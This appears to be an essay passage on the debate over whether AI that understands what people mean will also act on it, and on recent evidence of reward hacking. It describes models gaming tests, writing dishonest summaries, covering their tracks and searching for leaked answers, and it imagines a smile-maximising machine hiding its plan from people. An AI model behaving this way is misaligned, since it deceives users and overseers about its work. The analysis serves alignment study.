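Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. The nanny is a machine whose programmers told it to maximise human pleasure, so it plans to put everyone on a drip of a pleasure-giving drug. We would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd that other writers call a machine superintelligent when it reaches the same conclusion.

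Loosemore's argument depends on such a machine knowing that its abstract concepts may not refer to what it thinks they do, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. Suppose its programmers then tell it that they didn't intend the drip and that a design error is probably to blame. The scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care". Loosemore thinks this requires a *doctrine of logical infallibility*, under which a machine never questions a conclusion it has reached. A machine that followed this doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes would contain a contradiction. He predicts that it would notice this and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

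He also thinks the scenarios assume an outdated design, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and ranks outcomes by a single score. People seem instead to balance many weak constraints at once, so one bad definition can't determine what they do.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013, in a reply that became known by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He distinguished an AI being mistaken about the facts from an AI having a goal that people regret giving it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* applies this distinction to Loosemore's paper. The nanny would listen to the programmers, understand them and revise its beliefs, so it would know that they considered its goal a mistake. But its goal never included avoiding what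 they consider a mistake.

This is easier to see if we write down how such a machine chooses. It takes the action *a* with the highest expected score,

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

*U* is the score the machine's programmers wrote, and *P* is everything the machine believes about what its actions lead to. When the programmers protest, the machine learns what they want and what they may try to do, which changes *P* but not *U*.

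Suppose *U* counts smiling faces. Improving everyone's life would produce 8 billion of them, and covering the planet with artificial faces would produce 10²⁰. Even if people had a 99.99% chance of stopping the second plan before it produced anything, its expected yield would be 10¹⁶ faces, more than a million times as many as the first plan's. Knowing that people object also gives the machine a reason to hide the plan until nobody can stop it, so a better understanding of its makers makes the outcome worse.

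People can also know what something was "for" without being motivated by that purpose. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a MIRI research agenda that compares the problem to contraception. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but people who learn this do not decide that contraception is wrong.

Loosemore dismissed this kind of answer as incoherent, but it seems coherent enough for simple machines. A chess program could in principle discover that its owner was hoping to lose to her daughter, and still play the best move. His objection is stronger if the programmers left the goal's meaning open. If a machine's goal is to make people happy, and it treats the meaning of "happy" as unsettled, then the protest is evidence about its goal and should change its plan.

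The slogan can also mislead. Barnett points out that the danger Bensinger described was a machine that follows its written goal far too exactly, whatever its makers intended, rather than one that disobeys. The argument also shows only that a machine could understand people and still pursue something else. Showing that any particular way of building machines would have this result takes further argument.

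### Making "do what I mean" into a goal

An obvious remedy is to write the goal as "do what I mean". Loosemore proposes something similar: code that compares the machine's goal with what the programmers say they intended. He quotes Yudkowsky, who calls this an extremely good idea but points out that programmers can get such code wrong too. If the code makes the machine maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than improving it would.

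Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before it acts would rewire them first. If the machine can't act at all without an answer, it can't rewire them before asking. But somebody has to write that rule, and it has to specify what counts as acting, what counts as an answer, and whether an answer still counts if the machine worded its question to get it.

The old DWIM command could guess what a programmer meant only because other programmers had written the guessing procedure. Typing "do what I mean" into a machine that did not already act on people's meaning would only give it another sentence to interpret. Bensinger made the same point about a machine that is still learning. Telling it to understand the true meaning of people's sentences cannot get it started, because it may not yet understand that instruction. The brilliant machine it may later become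 cannot help anyone write the first version.

In the notation above, making "do what I mean" into a goal means replacing the fixed score *U* with an average over the things the speaker might have meant:

*U*(*o*) = Σ P(*v* | evidence) × *v*(*o*), summed over the candidate meanings *v*.

If the robot is 95% sure the stage manager wants the plastic strawberry and she says "no, a real one", nearly all the probability moves to the other candidate and the robot's ranking of the two strawberries reverses. A fixed score would not have changed. The developers don't have to know what she wants, but they have to specify which meanings the robot considers and what it treats as evidence for them. If it treats any "yes" from her as evidence, it has a reason to get a "yes" by whatever means it can. Barnett quotes an Arbital article that expressed the hope that a rule of this kind would be much shorter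 than a full description of human values. According to the article, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one.

Language models now learn from text how people make requests before developers reward them for doing what was asked. Nobody has to define "what she meant" in code, because the model probably already has a usable concept of it, and training can strengthen behaviour that depends on that concept. Bensinger's argument assumed the opposite order, in which programmers fix the goal first and the machine comes to understand people later. He has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language skills as good as GPT-4's to arrive so early.

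But training rewards what graders or automatic tests accept, which can differ from what the user meant. As with the labeller's button, "do what the user meant" and "do what earns a good mark" fit the same examples until a grader makes a mistake. So a written objective tends to fail where its author left something out, whereas a trained model may have learned from the start to do something else that also earned the reward.

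### What did GPT-4 change?

Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. The model usually did what people intended and gave reasonable answers when they asked which outcomes were good. He thought it came close to giving people a function they could consult about the value of an outcome, with judgement approaching an average person's. This was a stronger claim than that GPT-4 understood human values, since a machine could understand them but lie about them or stay silent. MIRI had called building such a function the problem of *value identification* and, as he read its publications, had expected it to be hard.

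Barnett had some good evidence for this reading. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a pretty realistic depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out many other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

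He conceded that MIRI had never said advanced AI would fail to understand people, and had always said that making AI care would be an additional difficulty. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that consulting it would make another machine pursue them. A year later he said he had worded his point carelessly, and restated it. Around 2015, he said, many people had pictured an AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but today's language models generally do what the user intended, which takes more than understanding it.

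Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. As in his note on the burning-building wish, he said the hard part was getting something so complicated into a machine's preferences, not its predictions. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well be part of the machine if anyone could build one but were never the main obstacle. He granted that he had not foreseen GPT-4 and had not worded his earlier explanations with such a system in mind. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he hadn't made.

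Soares accepts more of the argument. He thinks the best approach is probably to point a machine at people's judgement instead of describing goodness to it directly, and that learning human values is not all that hard if this can be made to work. But he would point it at careful people, not at GPT-4's model of them, because small flaws in that model could grow into large ones over a long chain of reasoning. He thinks making a powerful machine pursue any chosen goal at all is a much bigger problem.

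Others in the discussion tried to find out what the two sides disagreed about. One critic observed that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves much. The reply was that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the background, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow each step of its planning. That would be a real advantage if the rest of the system acted on the model's answers.

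A defender of MIRI's view argued that a machine's failures expose its false beliefs but not its bad preferences. A machine with wrong ideas about chemistry fails at chemistry, but it can be an excellent chemist and still have the wrong goals. A critic answered that developers can correct bad preferences too, by rewarding good conduct just as they reward correct answers. This works for conduct that developers can see and judge, but it doesn't distinguish a machine that wants to help from one that behaves well to earn the reward.

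Another commenter pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so it helps only if the intended goal becomes easier to specify than its rivals. The thousand strawberry labels had the same problem, because a learner that knew more about the labeller could describe "looks real to her" in fewer bits.

The most productive exchange was about whether good behaviour now is evidence of good behaviour later. One critic said that MIRI's side had always expected weak systems to behave well, and that the danger would come when a system was strong enough to get its way by other means. Barnett answered that current models did not seem to be waiting for that chance. The critic then agreed it was good news that AI had acquired broad knowledge of the world before much ability to pursue long-term goals. Barnett agreed that alignment might still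 become very difficult above some level of intelligence.

Barnett seems right that the over-literal genie is a poor description of how language models treat instructions. The evidence is weaker for his idea of connecting their judgements to a powerful optimiser. A function that judges ordinary outcomes about as well as a person can still badly overrate a few strange ones, and a strong search for the highest score would favour those. Robots trained on reward models have already learned to exploit much simpler errors.

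### Models that game the test

Barnett's claim was about what models usually do. The clearest exceptions since then are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Most of these cases involve automatically scored programming tasks. For example, o3 wrote code for the graphics chip and itself said that the code was not what the user intended.

Such cases were rare on most tasks. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on its broad collection of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the whole scoring function, it was more than 43 times as common, which works out at about 30% of runs or more. On one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists do research with real consequences, though METR thinks o3 could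 probably tell that the situation was contrived. People had taken the same tests and earned money for high scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. (They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

The 2026 results vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in none of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.9% of those by the older GPT-4o, and in 13.9% of those by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers trained it with automatic rewards without first showing it example answers, so its high rate may reflect that method.

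Results look worse on longer tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. This gap is weaker evidence about what the agents were trying to do, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time and some of the failures could be honest mistakes.

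Newer models have improved on some measures. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic asked its models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to point it out.

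Cheating has not declined generally, though. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. METR was trying to estimate how long a software task the model could handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

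In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui gave coding models hard problems from real software projects after removing the solutions and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still went looking for the solutions at some point, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models had learned in training environments that did leak the answers.

### Why would a model do what it knows is wrong?

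At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | How the model should describe its plan | When it should happen | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not know what the user meant | As acceptable | On unclear or unusual tasks | Clearer instructions, or a good lookup resource |
| It knows, but its goal is something else | As wrong, unless it gains by denying this | Wherever the goals conflict and it expects to succeed | Changing the goal |
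| It usually does what people mean, but training has left it with a bad habit | As wrong | On tasks like those where the shortcut once paid | Mending the faulty tests and training it again |

Not knowing what was meant explains more cases than o3's admission suggests. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models did not always admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted what it had done but described it as allowed, possibly because it had misunderstood the rules. A model that knew it had broken the rules might give the same answer if it had something to gain from denying it, so asking afterwards can't fully distinguish misunderstanding from knowingly breaking the rules.

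Many of the other results are consistent with cheating being a bad habit. It is rare on most tasks and common on those that resemble automatically scored training tasks. Gui's models looked for answers that were not there, and on one of METR's programming tasks, o3 often wrote code to read solutions that nobody had given it. METR wasn't sure this was cheating, but counted it because it looked like something the model had picked up in training.

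Other details are harder to explain as a habit. Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect, although a strong enough habit could explain that. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cover its tracks, which looks more like pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's. But a model could also learn concealment as a second habit if its training punished only the cheating that somebody noticed. METR warned about this in 2025 and suggested that developers who find an exploit should fix the scoring code instead of penalising the model. A lower rate of detected cheating in a new model is therefore an improvement only if the model has not become better at hiding it.

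These models differ from Bensinger's genie, which pursues one fixed goal everywhere, because they do what people mean most of the time and something else in particular settings. However, a habit that governed enough of a system's behaviour would be hard to tell from a goal. One way to tell them apart is to make a shortcut stop working. A model whose only goal is the score should abandon the shortcut once it detects the change, while a model with a habit might keep using it. Gui's models kept widening their search after finding nothing in the first places, but this does not decide the question, because they had no conclusive evidence that there was nothing left to find.
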